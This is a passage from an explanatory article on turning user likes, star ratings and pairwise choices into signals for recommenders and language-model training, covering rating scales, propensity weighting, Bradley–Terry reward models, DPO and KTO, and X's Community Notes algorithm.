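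People who think they are reviewing may also give high ratings to what they admire rather than what they want to watch. Netflix executive Todd Yellin said users rated prestige documentaries higher than popular romantic comedies and action films, according to The Fader's *Netflix Has Scrapped Its Star Ratings System* (2017). The Washington Times (2017) reported that Netflix's analysts found little correlation between people's ratings and what they ended up watching, and Yellin said the company had come to treat behaviour as the more important signal.

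Fewer buttons probably explain only part of Netflix's threefold increase in ratings. In Sparling and Sen's survey, thumbs produced 6 per cent more ratings than stars. That survey asked people to rate everything they could, which left less room for an increase, but Netflix attributes its own result to people understanding what thumbs were for. A company whose users already understand its stars should not expect to triple its ratings by switching to thumbs.

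### How much information a press carries

Information theory gives a way to compare many coarse ratings with fewer fine ones. One bit is the information in an error-free answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Uneven answers carry less, because they are easier to guess in advance. If a share q of answers are yes, an error-free answer carries

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

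bits. This is 1 when q is 0.5 and falls towards 0 as q approaches 0 or 1.

Suppose half of users like an output and half dislike it, and one press in ten is wrong because of a slip or a passing mood. Each press then carries 1 − H(0.1) = 0.53 bits about what the user thinks, so thirty presses about unrelated outputs carry about 16 bits. If the same people would have given only ten ratings on a five-star scale, each rating would have to carry 1.6 bits to match. A rating can carry at most log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, and only if users choose all five levels equally often and never make mistakes.

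Users sometimes rate things inconsistently, and researchers can measure this by asking them to rate the same thing again. *I Like It... I Like It Not* (Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, 2009) studied this inconsistency in film ratings. A follow-up with Nava Tintarev, *Rate it again*, used repeated ratings to reduce it before predicting what people would like. Re-rating doesn't reveal errors that people repeat, such as politely thanking an assistant for work that failed.

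*How Many Bits Per Rating* (Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) used repeat ratings of films to estimate how much information a rating carries. It calculated how much a person's first rating of a film reveals about their second. If the person's underlying preference stays the same and the errors on the two occasions are unrelated, this estimate cannot exceed the information that one rating carries about that preference. In the example with 10 per cent wrong presses, two presses would disagree 18 per cent of the time, and the method would give 1 − H(0.18) = 0.32 bits instead of the true 0.53. However, if people remember their first rating and repeat it, the estimate can be too high.

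Using film ratings from an earlier experiment, Kluver and colleagues estimated that each rating carried 0.423 bits of information on a two-point scale, 0.825 on a six-point scale and 0.813 on a ten-point scale. So increasing the scale from two points to six added information, but increasing it to ten added no more.

On those figures, a six-point rating carries about 1.95 times as much information as a thumb, so switching to thumbs gains information only if the number of ratings nearly doubles. Thumbs would yield 3 × 0.423 = 1.27 bits for every 0.825 from the six-point scale with Netflix's threefold increase, but only 0.45 with the 6 per cent increase in Sparling and Sen's survey. These comparisons assume that the additional ratings are as informative as the others, which they may not be if users add them with less care.

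Kluver and colleagues also estimated information per second by combining their figures with Sparling and Sen's rating times. Thumbs were faster than the ten-point scale but not nearly twice as fast, so they gave only 0.108 bits per second, compared with 0.188 for the ten-point scale. The information figures and the times came from different studies with different users. A better test would assign people to different scales and ask them to rate the same items twice, but nobody had done this when the researchers presented their work.

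*The Effect of Feedback Granularity on Recommender Systems Performance* (2022) gives a result more favourable to thumbs. It varied both the coarseness of ratings and the chance of receiving them, then measured how well recommenders put the best items near the top of a list. In most cases, even a small drop in the number of ratings affected the rankings more than a coarser scale did. A recommender may not need all the detail in a rating to get the order of a list roughly right, so the number of bits lost can overstate how much users are affected.

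Coarse ratings are less useful when everyone agrees. Suppose a recipe deserves six out of ten and every user thinks so. They all press thumbs-up, as they would for a recipe that deserved nine, so even a thousand presses cannot distinguish the two. If tastes vary, the better recipe will get a larger share of likes. In *Reviews or Ratings*, Murphy (2025) mathematically analyses the trade-off between detailed reviews and more frequent ones, and likewise finds that simple reviews perform worse when consumers are more alike.

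#### When nearly everyone presses like

If 95 per cent of users are happy and nobody presses the wrong button, each press carries only H(0.95) = 0.29 bits. If one press in ten is wrong, this falls to 0.12 bits. Mistaken dislikes then make up 9.5 per cent of all presses and genuine ones 4.5 per cent, so about two-thirds of the dislikes are mistakes.

Switching to five stars would not help much if people used them as they did on YouTube. Suppose 90 per cent of ratings are five stars, 5 per cent are one star and the remaining 5 per cent are split evenly among two, three and four stars. An error-free rating would carry 0.65 bits of information, compared with 0.47 for a button that recorded only whether the user gave five stars.

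It is better to add another level among the likes. Netflix added a double thumbs-up in April 2022, its first change to the ratings since 2017, according to The Next Web's *Netflix's new 'double thumbs up' rating isn't enough for nerds like us* (2022). The three levels are "Not for me", "I like this" and "Love this!", according to The Streamable's *Confirmed*. Netflix's *Double the Thumbs For Even Better Recommendations* explains that members' feelings could go beyond a like or dislike. A single thumbs-up still leads to similar suggestions, while a double one makes them more specific. For instance, someone who loved *Bridgerton* might see more shows with its cast or from its production company.

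Adding a "love" button can provide more information than splitting the dislikes. Suppose 10 per cent of members dislike a film, 60 per cent like it and 30 per cent love it. Without errors, each rating carries 0.47 bits with two buttons and 1.30 with three. Splitting the dislikes into two equal groups instead would raise the total only to 0.57. A third level also helps distinguish a passable output that gets many likes from one that fewer people love. Users won't all draw the line between liking and loving in the same place, which is one reason some companies ask people to compare two outputs instead.

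### When a coarser scale is fairer

Ratings contain some information that a company should not use. Kluver and colleagues define a preference as a tendency to behave consistently as if something had value. By that definition, a customer who always gives non-white workers slightly lower marks is expressing a preference, and a scale that reliably records that preference scores well on bits per rating.

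In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Tristan Botelho, Sora Jun, Demetrius Humes and Katherine DeCelles studied a home-services platform in the United States and Canada. Customers rated workers on five stars, and the platform used the ratings to calculate pay. The data covered 100,759 jobs and nearly 70,000 ratings, according to *Thumbs Up*, an account from Rice Business at Jun's university. Non-white workers averaged 4.72 stars and white workers 4.79, and non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned.

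The platform then switched to thumbs without announcing it, which let the researchers compare ratings and pay before and after. After the switch, they no longer found racial gaps in either. White workers received positive ratings 95.9 per cent of the time, and non-white workers 95.4 per cent. Rice Business says the change completely eliminated the disparity for new workers.

*A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* offers an explanation based on inflated ratings. About 85 per cent of customers gave five stars, so four stars counted as a low rating even if the customer meant it as praise. A customer with a slight bias could give a good worker four stars without thinking of it as a complaint. With thumbs, the same customer had to decide whether the work was good or bad, and good work usually got a thumbs-up.

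Their online experiments suggest that the wording of the question matters as well as the number of buttons. Participants who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality were more likely to give non-white workers low ratings on five stars, but this tendency was weaker with thumbs. When the researchers told participants to consider only whether the performance was good or bad, those with stronger racist beliefs also rated non-white workers more favourably on five stars. A company that wants to keep five-star ratings could therefore try asking a clearer question.

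The platform study covered only male workers, and the researchers call for replication with women and in other settings. Similar biases could affect recommenders, which also rank the work of identifiable people, such as musicians and video creators.

Thumbs still had a drawback here. About 96 per cent of presses were positive, so each one carried only about a quarter of a bit of information, which made it hard to tell a competent worker from an excellent one. The researchers suggest that a company needing more detail ask about several well-defined criteria, each with two possible answers. A cooking assistant could ask whether a recipe was good and whether it was quick enough, and the user with the two-hour dinner could answer yes to the first and no to the second.

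### Why the people who press are a biased sample

Even a well-chosen scale records only the opinions of people who use it. Suppose 1,000 people receive the same recipe and 100 of them are unhappy with it. If 20 per cent of the unhappy users press dislike and 2 per cent of the 900 happy users press like, the system records 20 dislikes and 18 likes. Dislikes then make up 53 per cent of presses, although only 10 per cent of users are unhappy.

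Collecting more presses doesn't correct this bias. If the company had a million users with the same habits, it would get 38,000 presses, and 53 per cent would still be dislikes. The bias can also favour likes, as on YouTube, where people mainly rated videos they loved.

#### Weighting each press

If the company knows how likely each kind of user is to press a button, it can correct the count. An opinion's propensity is the probability that it reaches the data. Inverse-propensity weighting divides each recorded opinion by its propensity, so that it also counts for similar users who pressed nothing. Here each dislike counts as 1/0.2 = 5 users and each like as 1/0.02 = 50. The 20 dislikes represent 100 people and the 18 likes represent 900, which gives the correct dislike rate of 10 per cent.

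Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied this method to recommenders. They treat showing someone a film like giving a patient a drug: the company sees how people responded to what they received and wants to know how they would have responded to something else. Their estimate of a recommender's average error is

(1/N) × Σ δᵢ / pᵢ,

where N is the number of all user-item pairs, including those without ratings. The sum covers only the pairs with ratings, δᵢ is the recommender's error on pair i and pᵢ is the propensity of that rating. With known propensities, this estimate is correct on average. The same weights can go into training, so that an error on a rarely observed kind of rating costs more.

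To test the estimate, Schnabel and colleagues used a model to fill in every missing rating in a film dataset and treated the result as the truth. They then revealed about 5 per cent of the ratings, with high ratings much more likely to appear. One flawed predictor gave five stars to some one-star films, and another gave five stars to the same number of four-star films. Their true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars. The unweighted estimates were 0.011 and 0.173, which wrongly ranked the first predictor as better because the revealed data contained few one-star films and so few of its mistakes. The weighted estimates averaged 0.102 and 0.026, matching the true errors.

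Weighting also improved predictions on real data. In a Yahoo music dataset, people rated songs of their choice, and some also rated ten songs picked at random. Training on the chosen songs with weights gave a mean squared error of 0.989 on the random ones, compared with 1.891 without weights. In a simulated coat shop, where 290 people rated both coats they had looked at and coats picked at random, weighting reduced the error from 1.202 to 1.093.

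#### When the weights cannot be known

A company knows the propensities, the probabilities of observing each opinion, when it controls which opinions it observes. For example, if it shows users randomly chosen items and everyone responds, it has set these probabilities itself. If users decide whether to press a button, the probabilities also depend on their decisions, so the company has to estimate the propensities.

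The company cannot do this from the presses alone. The 20 dislikes and 18 likes could also have come from 500 unhappy users, 4 per cent of whom pressed, and 500 happy users, 3.6 per cent of whom did. In both cases the company sees 38 presses and 962 users who pressed neither button, but 10 per cent of users are unhappy in the first case and 50 per cent in the second.

The company can estimate how often happy and unhappy users press the buttons by surveying a small random sample of recipients. Suppose everyone in the sample answers and 10 per cent are unhappy. Dislikes came from 2 per cent of all users, so unhappy users must press dislike at a rate of 0.02/0.10 = 20 per cent. Likes came from 1.8 per cent, so happy users press like at a rate of 0.018/0.90 = 2 per cent. Schnabel and colleagues used this method for the Yahoo data, setting aside 5 per cent of the random-song test data to estimate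 how common each rating really was.

The weights help the company learn from its ordinary clicks, for example to find out which of thousands of recipes people dislike. It doesn't need them to find out how many users are unhappy overall, because the survey has already shown that. Using them this way assumes that unhappy users press equally often whatever the recipe. It also assumes that most people answered the survey, since a survey that most people skip has the same problem as the buttons.

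*Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) notes that unbiased ratings are costly and scarce, and describes methods that use a few of them to correct weights estimated from a much larger set of biased ratings.

Companies can also estimate propensities from what they know about users and items, without a random survey. Schnabel and colleagues did this for the coats, using details such as the shopper's age group and whether the shop had promoted the coat. The method assumes that among people and items with the same recorded details, the decision to rate doesn't depend on opinion. In the recipe example, the decision does depend on opinion. If the company has no details that distinguish happy from unhappy users, it will estimate a propensity of 3.8 per cent for everyone, weight all presses equally and still get 53 per cent dislikes.

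Estimated weights don't have to be perfect. In Schnabel and colleagues' film experiment, weights based on even poor estimates of the propensities did no worse than no weights. However, all of those estimates used at least a small random sample of ratings.

If unrecorded causes might affect who responds, a team can use a range instead of a single estimate. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) describes an earlier method that assumes the true propensity is within a set distance of the estimate, then trains the model for the worst case within that distance. In the recipe example, suppose the team is confident only that between 10 and 40 per cent of unhappy users press dislike. The 20 dislikes then represent between 50 and 200 people, so between 5 and 20 per cent of users are unhappy, which is a wide range but excludes 53 per cent.

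Very small propensities make the results unstable. Each like in the example counts as 50 people, so if 24 happy users had pressed instead of 18, they would have counted as 1,200 people when there were only 900. Schnabel and colleagues also test a version that divides by the sum of the weights instead of the known number of users. Its estimates usually vary less but have a small bias. With 24 likes, it would still put the unhappy share at 100/1,300, or 7.7 per cent. If some users never press at all, such as people who find every recipe merely adequate, the method cannot recover their opinions because it has no presses to weight.

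### Why silence is not a dislike

When a company offers only a like button, a user who doesn't press it may not dislike the item. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) describes a similar problem with a television recommender built from viewing records, without any ratings. Someone who hadn't watched a show might never have heard of it.

Ignoring the silences would not have worked either. The remaining data would have consisted entirely of shows that people had watched, and a model could have fitted it perfectly by predicting that everyone likes everything. Hu and colleagues therefore kept the silences but gave them little weight. For each person and show, they recorded a preference p, which is 1 if the person watched any of the show and 0 if not, and a confidence c in that preference:

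c = 1 + αr.

Here r is how many times the person watched the show, counting partial viewings as fractions, and α is a constant. They found that α = 40 worked well. With that value, a show someone watched twice gets p = 1 with confidence 81, and one they watched 70 per cent of gets p = 1 with confidence 29. An unwatched show gets p = 0 with confidence 1.

Training multiplies each squared error by its confidence. If the model predicts 0.5 for an unwatched show, the weighted error is 1 × 0.5² = 0.25. For the show watched twice, the same prediction gives 81 × 0.5² = 20.25. The model can therefore predict, with little penalty, that someone would enjoy a show they have never watched if people with similar habits watched it. Unwatched shows still matter collectively, because someone who has watched five shows may have left thousands unwatched.

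Watching a show twice increases the confidence but leaves the preference at 1. Hu and colleagues point out that people may watch a series they quite like every week and a favourite film only once, so the amount of viewing is a poor measure of how much they like something. Repeated viewing is better evidence that they like it at all, since a single viewing might only mean that the television stayed on the same channel.

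The confidence weights do not correct for differences in who responds. A propensity is the probability of observing an opinion, and a team can sometimes measure it. Hu and colleagues instead chose α by seeing what worked. Suppose 80 per cent of users like a chatbot's factual answer and 60 per cent like its affectionate one. If 0.1 per cent of those who like the factual answer press the heart, and 0.3 per cent of those who like the affectionate one do, the factual answer gets hearts from 0.08 per cent of users and the affectionate one from 0.18 per cent. Counting each heart 41 times as heavily as each silence raises both predictions but leaves the affectionate answer ahead. To find out that more people like the factual answer, the company would have to ask some of the users who pressed nothing.

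## Turning yes-or-no answers into a training objective

Engineers have to turn likes, dislikes and choices between answers into a number that training can raise or lower. The simplest is the predicted chance that a user will press a button. Han and colleagues used a million examples to train their model to predict whether a user would give a message a heart. Because hearts were rare, they oversampled the messages that had one until these made up 10 per cent of the data. Oversampling makes the predicted probabilities far too high but shouldn't change their order, which is what matters for choosing between answers. They then checked the predictions against live tests of ten versions of Meta's chatbot and found a correlation of 0.95 between a version's average predicted score and the change in how often users gave it hearts.

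These predictions can't rank two answers that everyone likes, such as a curry recipe and a pasta recipe. A pairwise comparison, which asks people which of the two is better, could show that most prefer the pasta, but not whether either recipe is good.

### Scores from pairwise comparisons

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a score r and assumes that the chance of someone preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

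P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50 per cent, 1 gives 73 per cent, 2 gives 88 per cent and 3 gives 95 per cent. Conversely, if a share p of people prefer A, the difference is ln[p / (1 − p)], so a share of 73 per cent implies a difference of 1.

The model can also predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made. If 73 per cent prefer the pasta to the curry and 73 per cent prefer the curry to a stew, the pasta scores 2 points more than the stew, and 88 per cent should prefer the pasta to the stew. Adding 10 to every score would not change these predictions, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores.

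The model can measure how much better one option is only when some people prefer the other. If all 100 people prefer the pasta, the best-fitting difference in scores is infinite, even if each of them finds it only slightly better. In practice, engineers limit how large the scores can grow, but the size of the difference then depends on that limit instead of on people's preferences.

### Fitting a reward model

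To build a reward model, engineers commonly take a trained language model and replace the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single score. Han and colleagues made their helpfulness reward model this way, using comparisons by expert annotators. For each comparison, the model scores both answers, and the loss is

−ln σ(r_w − r_l),

where r_w is the score of the answer the person chose and r_l the score of the one they rejected.

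Suppose the model scores the pasta 0.5 and the stew 1.0, and a user picks the pasta. The model gave that choice a probability of σ(−0.5) = 0.38, so the loss is 0.97. The update raises the pasta's score and lowers the stew's, each in proportion to 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. If the pasta had already been 2 points ahead, this factor would have been only 0.12. When 73 out of 100 people pick the pasta, the updates cancel out once its score is 1 point higher than the stew's, because 73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73.

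A reward model applies what it learns from one comparison to others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that this can lead it to contradict a preference that everyone shares. For example, suppose a reward model can only add or subtract points in proportion to cooking time. Everyone prefers a 20-minute soup to a 15-minute one, but prefers both to recipes that take one or two hours. The best overall fit subtracts points for every extra minute, so the 15-minute soup scores higher than the 20-minute one. Real reward models can represent far more than cooking time, but some richer kinds of model have the same problem.

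### Training on likes and dislikes without pairs

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. It measures how much training has changed an answer's probability:

r = ln[π(o | x) / π_ref(o | x)].

Here π is the policy being trained and π_ref is the model before training. DPO multiplies r by a constant β and uses the result as the answer's Bradley–Terry score. The loss has the same form as before, so each update makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

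Users who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down usually see only one answer, so there is no second answer to compare it with. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) therefore designed KTO, a training objective for answers rated one at a time. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and that losses usually weigh more than equal gains.

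#### How KTO works

KTO sorts the examples into desirable ones, such as answers with a thumbs-up, and undesirable ones. It then calculates r for each answer, which is the natural log of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability before training. If training has raised the probability of each token in a 200-token answer by 10 per cent, r is 200 × ln 1.1, or about 19.

KTO needs a reference point, z₀, to show whether 19 is a large increase. In theory z₀ is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the original model. Calculating this exactly would be slow, so KTO estimates it by pairing each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, averaging r over these mismatched pairs, and replacing a negative average with zero.

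The value of an example is

- λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) if it is desirable, and
- λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) if it is undesirable.

The weights λ_D and λ_U are both 1 by default, and the training objective is to maximize the values. If β is 0.1 and z₀ is 4, a liked answer with r = 19 has a value of σ(1.5) = 0.82. If users had disliked it, its value would be 0.18, and training would push its probability down.

The reference point discourages indiscriminate changes. A model might make a liked answer more likely by starting every reply with that answer's cheerful opening, whatever the question. That would raise r for the mismatched pairs too. If z₀ also reached 19, the liked answer's value would fall back to 0.5, where it was before training. In one of the original experiments, removing the reference point reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53.5 to 49.5 per cent.

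KTO also makes only small updates for examples far from the reference point. When r is 50 above z₀, the push is about 3 per cent of its maximum. A mistaken dislike of an answer that the model strongly favours therefore has little effect. A correct dislike of such an answer also has little effect, so the model may not learn from some of its worst mistakes.

#### When likes far outnumber dislikes

With equal weights, the more common kind of feedback dominates training. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

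(λ_D × number of desirable examples) / (λ_U × number of undesirable examples)

is between 1 and 1.5. With 9,000 likes and 1,000 dislikes, a company could leave λ_D at 1 and set λ_U between 6 and 9. The range comes from experiments, and the researchers suggest giving undesirable examples more total weight when avoiding harm matters most, as in preventing toxic answers. Here that would mean setting λ_U above 9. None of these settings corrects for users who press nothing.

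An excess of likes may be easier to handle than an excess of dislikes. In *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, Guo, Li and Chen (2025) removed 99 per cent of either the desirable or the undesirable examples from a dataset. Another language model then compared the trained model's answers with the ones people had originally chosen. KTO won 48.3 per cent of these comparisons with few undesirable examples, but only 22.6 per cent with few desirable ones, when it also produced many repeated and meaningless tokens. Their own method, PRO, also failed at first with few desirable examples, but reached 57.2 per cent after they strengthened the part of the loss that keeps the model close to its original version. A company with very few likes may therefore need to limit how far the model changes, as well as adjust the weights.

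#### How KTO compares with DPO

In 2024 Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. To compare the two methods on the same data, they split each pair of answers into one desirable and one undesirable example. In one experiment they kept only one answer per prompt, which removed 72 per cent of the training data. The KTO model's answers still beat the reference answers in 63.1 per cent of comparisons, against 60.0 per cent for DPO trained on the full set, though the margins of error overlapped.

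Later results are mixed. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) found that KTO performed worse than DPO on average across four models. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained models of several sizes with the same software and data and found that the ranking of the algorithms depended on model size.

| Study and test | KTO | DPO |
|---|---:|---:|
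| Ethayarajh and colleagues, GSM8K (%) | 53.5 | 40.0 |
| Guo and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length (%) | 17.4 | 18.4 |
| Guo and colleagues, MT-Bench | 5.98 | 5.52 |
| *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, MT-Bench, four models | 8.78 | 9.05 |
| Li, GSM8K, 1.5 billion parameters (%) | 51.2 | 49.1 |
| Li, GSM8K, 7 billion parameters (%) | 80.2 | 83.9 |

AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench use language models to judge answers to open-ended requests. Li also tested DPO and 19 alternatives, including KTO, on the smaller of those two models, and none of the alternatives was significantly better than DPO. Li estimates that the choice of loss changes accuracy by about 1 percentage point, while model size changes it by about 50 points. However, KTO and DPO differed by nearly 4 points at 7 billion parameters.

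These studies mostly created their likes and dislikes by splitting pairs. This makes the comparison of the losses fair, but it leaves out KTO's main practical advantage, its ability to use feedback DPO would have to discard. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) comes closer to this use by labelling programs by whether they pass tests. KTO could learn from a failing program even when no passing program was available to pair with it. In one set of results, KTO and DPO were within about 1 percentage point of each other on all seven measures. So a company that already has likes and dislikes has little reason to collect pairs just to use DPO.

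Mathematically, too, feedback on single answers can be enough. Guo and colleagues show that DPO's loss, averaged over all possible comparisons, can be rewritten using a separate score for each answer, which is its chance of beating a random alternative minus one half. An answer that wins 70 per cent of the time gets 0.2. Likes and dislikes can replace this score if each like counts as +½ and each dislike as −½, with the average subtracted. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) likewise shows that training a model to tell liked answers from disliked ones indirectly minimises the DPO loss.

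BCO sets its reference point differently from KTO. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) explains that BCO averages over both liked and disliked answers in the batch instead of using mismatched ones, and that this reduces bias and makes training more stable.

Even when pairs are available, DPO has another weakness. Its loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' r values, so it is the same for a chosen answer at 10 and a rejected one at −10 as for a chosen answer at −10 and a rejected one at −30. Training can therefore make both answers less likely, leaving more probability for answers that nobody has judged. In Guo and colleagues' tests, DPO's answers grew much longer during training while their quality fell. KTO doesn't compare answers in this way, but in one run its answers also got worse while doubling in length.

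### When votes reveal strength of preference

Suppose 60 per cent of users slightly prefer answer A, by 0.2 on the Bradley–Terry scale, and 40 per cent strongly prefer B, by 3. If preference strengths are comparable between people, B is better on average by 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 1.08.

If everyone always votes for the answer they prefer, A wins 60 to 40, and a reward model trained on those votes would score A 0.41 higher than B. The votes would be the same if B's supporters cared as little as A's.

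Now suppose each person's votes follow the Bradley–Terry model. Users with a slight preference for A choose it only σ(0.2) = 55 per cent of the time, while users who strongly prefer B choose A only σ(−3) = 5 per cent of the time. A's share is

0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.35,

so B wins by about 65 to 35. A's supporters vote almost at random and largely cancel each other out. The information about strength comes from their inconsistency.

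This works only if people are less consistent when they care less. Suppose everyone instead presses the wrong button 10 per cent of the time because they are in a hurry. A is then chosen 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58 per cent of the time, and the reward model again gives the higher score to the answer that is worse on average.

Even votes that follow Bradley–Terry reveal little about how strong a very strong preference is. If B's supporters preferred it by 10 instead of 3, B's average advantage would rise from 1.08 to 3.88. Its share of the vote would rise only from 65 to 67 per cent, because supporters who prefer it by 3 already choose it 95 per cent of the time.

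Engineers can also discard information about preference strength before training. Halpern and colleagues note that many systems reduce several people's votes on a pair to a single label, the majority's choice, so a 51–49 split and a 99–1 split produce the same label.

#### Hidden differences among raters

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgments but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is voting. One example is an assistant that helps students apply to American colleges. Most users have high incomes and prefer other information to information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. A reward model trained on everyone's votes learns to leave out the information about Pell Grants, although some students need it.

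Even if votes follow Bradley–Terry, the option that is better on average might get fewer votes. Suppose 80 per cent of users prefer other content to grant information by 1, and 20 per cent prefer the grant information by 10. The grant information is better on average by 1.2, but it gets only 0.8 × 0.27 + 0.2 × 1 = 42 per cent of the votes.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with enough comparisons and no restrictions on the scores, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives. Ranking by Borda count favours answers that do reasonably well against everything else, but the ranking also depends on which alternatives are in the data.

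Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B. Engineers then add a reworded copy of B that everyone finds slightly worse than B and that also loses to A by 60 to 40. A wins an average of 60 per cent of its votes, while B wins 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against its copy, an average of 70 per cent. B now ranks above A, although nobody's opinion of either has changed. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models readily produce such near-copies. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but engineers still have to decide what counts as close.

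Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average strength of preference from pooled comparisons. Halpern and colleagues explain that with one vote per person, a population that doesn't care looks the same as one split between two passionate camps, because both vote 50–50. Having everyone vote twice on the same pair can help, because members of the two camps would repeat their choices, while indifferent people would often switch. The time people take to decide can also indicate how strongly they feel.

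Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without giving the model the criterion used for each comparison. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25.1 per cent of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its predicted range reduced this to 13.4 per cent, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. Using the middle of the range gave a rate of 32.1 per cent, so the improvement came from the cautious scoring.

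#### How much satisfaction can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how badly training on comparisons can serve users on average. It defines distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average satisfaction any policy could achieve to the average satisfaction the trained policy achieves. A distortion of 2 means that some population could have been twice as satisfied, on average, with a different policy.

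This analysis assumes that satisfaction runs from 0 to 1 and that each person votes according to the Bradley–Terry model, with a constant k for how consistently people follow their preferences. At k = 5, someone with the strongest possible preference votes for their preferred option 99.3 per cent of the time. If each user makes only one comparison, every training method has a distortion of at least 2.5 at this value of k. For large k, the minimum is about k/2.

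The standard approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model and trains the policy on its scores. Gölz and colleagues found that RLHF's distortion is at least about k, roughly twice the minimum. When training also has to keep the policy close to the original model, as it usually does, the distortion can grow exponentially with k. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum in both cases. It looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the votes against those of any other policy, instead of giving each answer a score.

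*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers people had compared and the answers the original model tends to give. Without this mismatch, a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. Together, both papers, which Haghtalab co-wrote, suggest collecting comparisons of the current model's own answers instead of reusing comparisons of another model's. Both results depend on people voting less consistently when they care less, so they don't show that RLHF works well when votes don't reflect how much people care.

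### Rewarding agreement between people who usually disagree

A company can also count the same votes in a way that favours broad agreement. On X, the Community Notes programme lets users write notes that add context to potentially misleading posts. Other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, according to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), and the ratings determine whether X shows the note publicly. The model behind this decision dates from the programme's earlier version, which *Birdwatch* (2022) describes. It predicts each rating as

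r̂ = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n,

where 1 means helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 0 not helpful. The four terms are:

- μ, the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful;
- i_u, how lenient rater u is;
- i_n, how helpful note n is after accounting for the other terms;
- f_u × f_n, the match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's.

The model infers raters' viewpoints from which people tend to agree with one another. X publishes a note only if i_n reaches about 0.4. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) gives a second condition, that f_n must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which excludes notes that are too one-sided.

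Suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient (i_u = 0), and earlier ratings have placed people in two camps with viewpoints of 1 and −1. Ninety people from the first camp call note A helpful, and ten from the second call it unhelpful. Fifty people from each camp rate note B, and 80 per cent of each group call it helpful. By a simple count, A is ahead by 90 per cent to 80.

To match A's ratings, the model has to predict 1 for the first camp and 0 for the other, which requires i_n = 0.3 and f_n = 0.5. To match B's, it has to predict 0.8 for both camps, which requires i_n = 0.6 and f_n = 0, so only B passes the threshold.

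If only the first camp rates a note and all its raters call it helpful, i_n + f_n must equal 0.8, which many combinations satisfy. Training selects the combination with the smallest total penalty. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the penalties as 0.15 times i_n squared and 0.03 times f_n squared, which makes i_n 0.13 and f_n 0.67. The model therefore attributes most of the praise to shared viewpoint and does not publish the note. If the other camp also calls it helpful, viewpoint can no longer explain the ratings, and i_n rises to about 0.8.

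X's version of the model places viewpoints on a single line. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) finds two main lines of disagreement among raters, so a note could satisfy both sides of one dispute while dividing people on the other. People who know how the model works may also be able to manipulate it by coordinating their ratings. According to *Gaming Consensus* (2026), X's safeguards include checks for groups of people who rate together and waiting periods to collect more ratings.

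#### Effects and costs

Studies disagree about how much published notes reduce the spread of misleading posts. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimated how each post would have spread without its note and found that notes significantly reduced views, reposts, likes and replies. It also measured the effect on a post's total engagement, which is smaller for late notes because a note can't undo earlier spread. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites a study that found an average reduction of 61 per cent in the spread of misleading posts, and a more recent one by the same researchers that found no effect on engagement.

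People who see notes identify misleading posts more accurately, and they trust notes more than unexplained warning labels. But *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025), a review, reports that notes also lead to angrier replies and can draw attention to a misleading post, bringing its author more followers.

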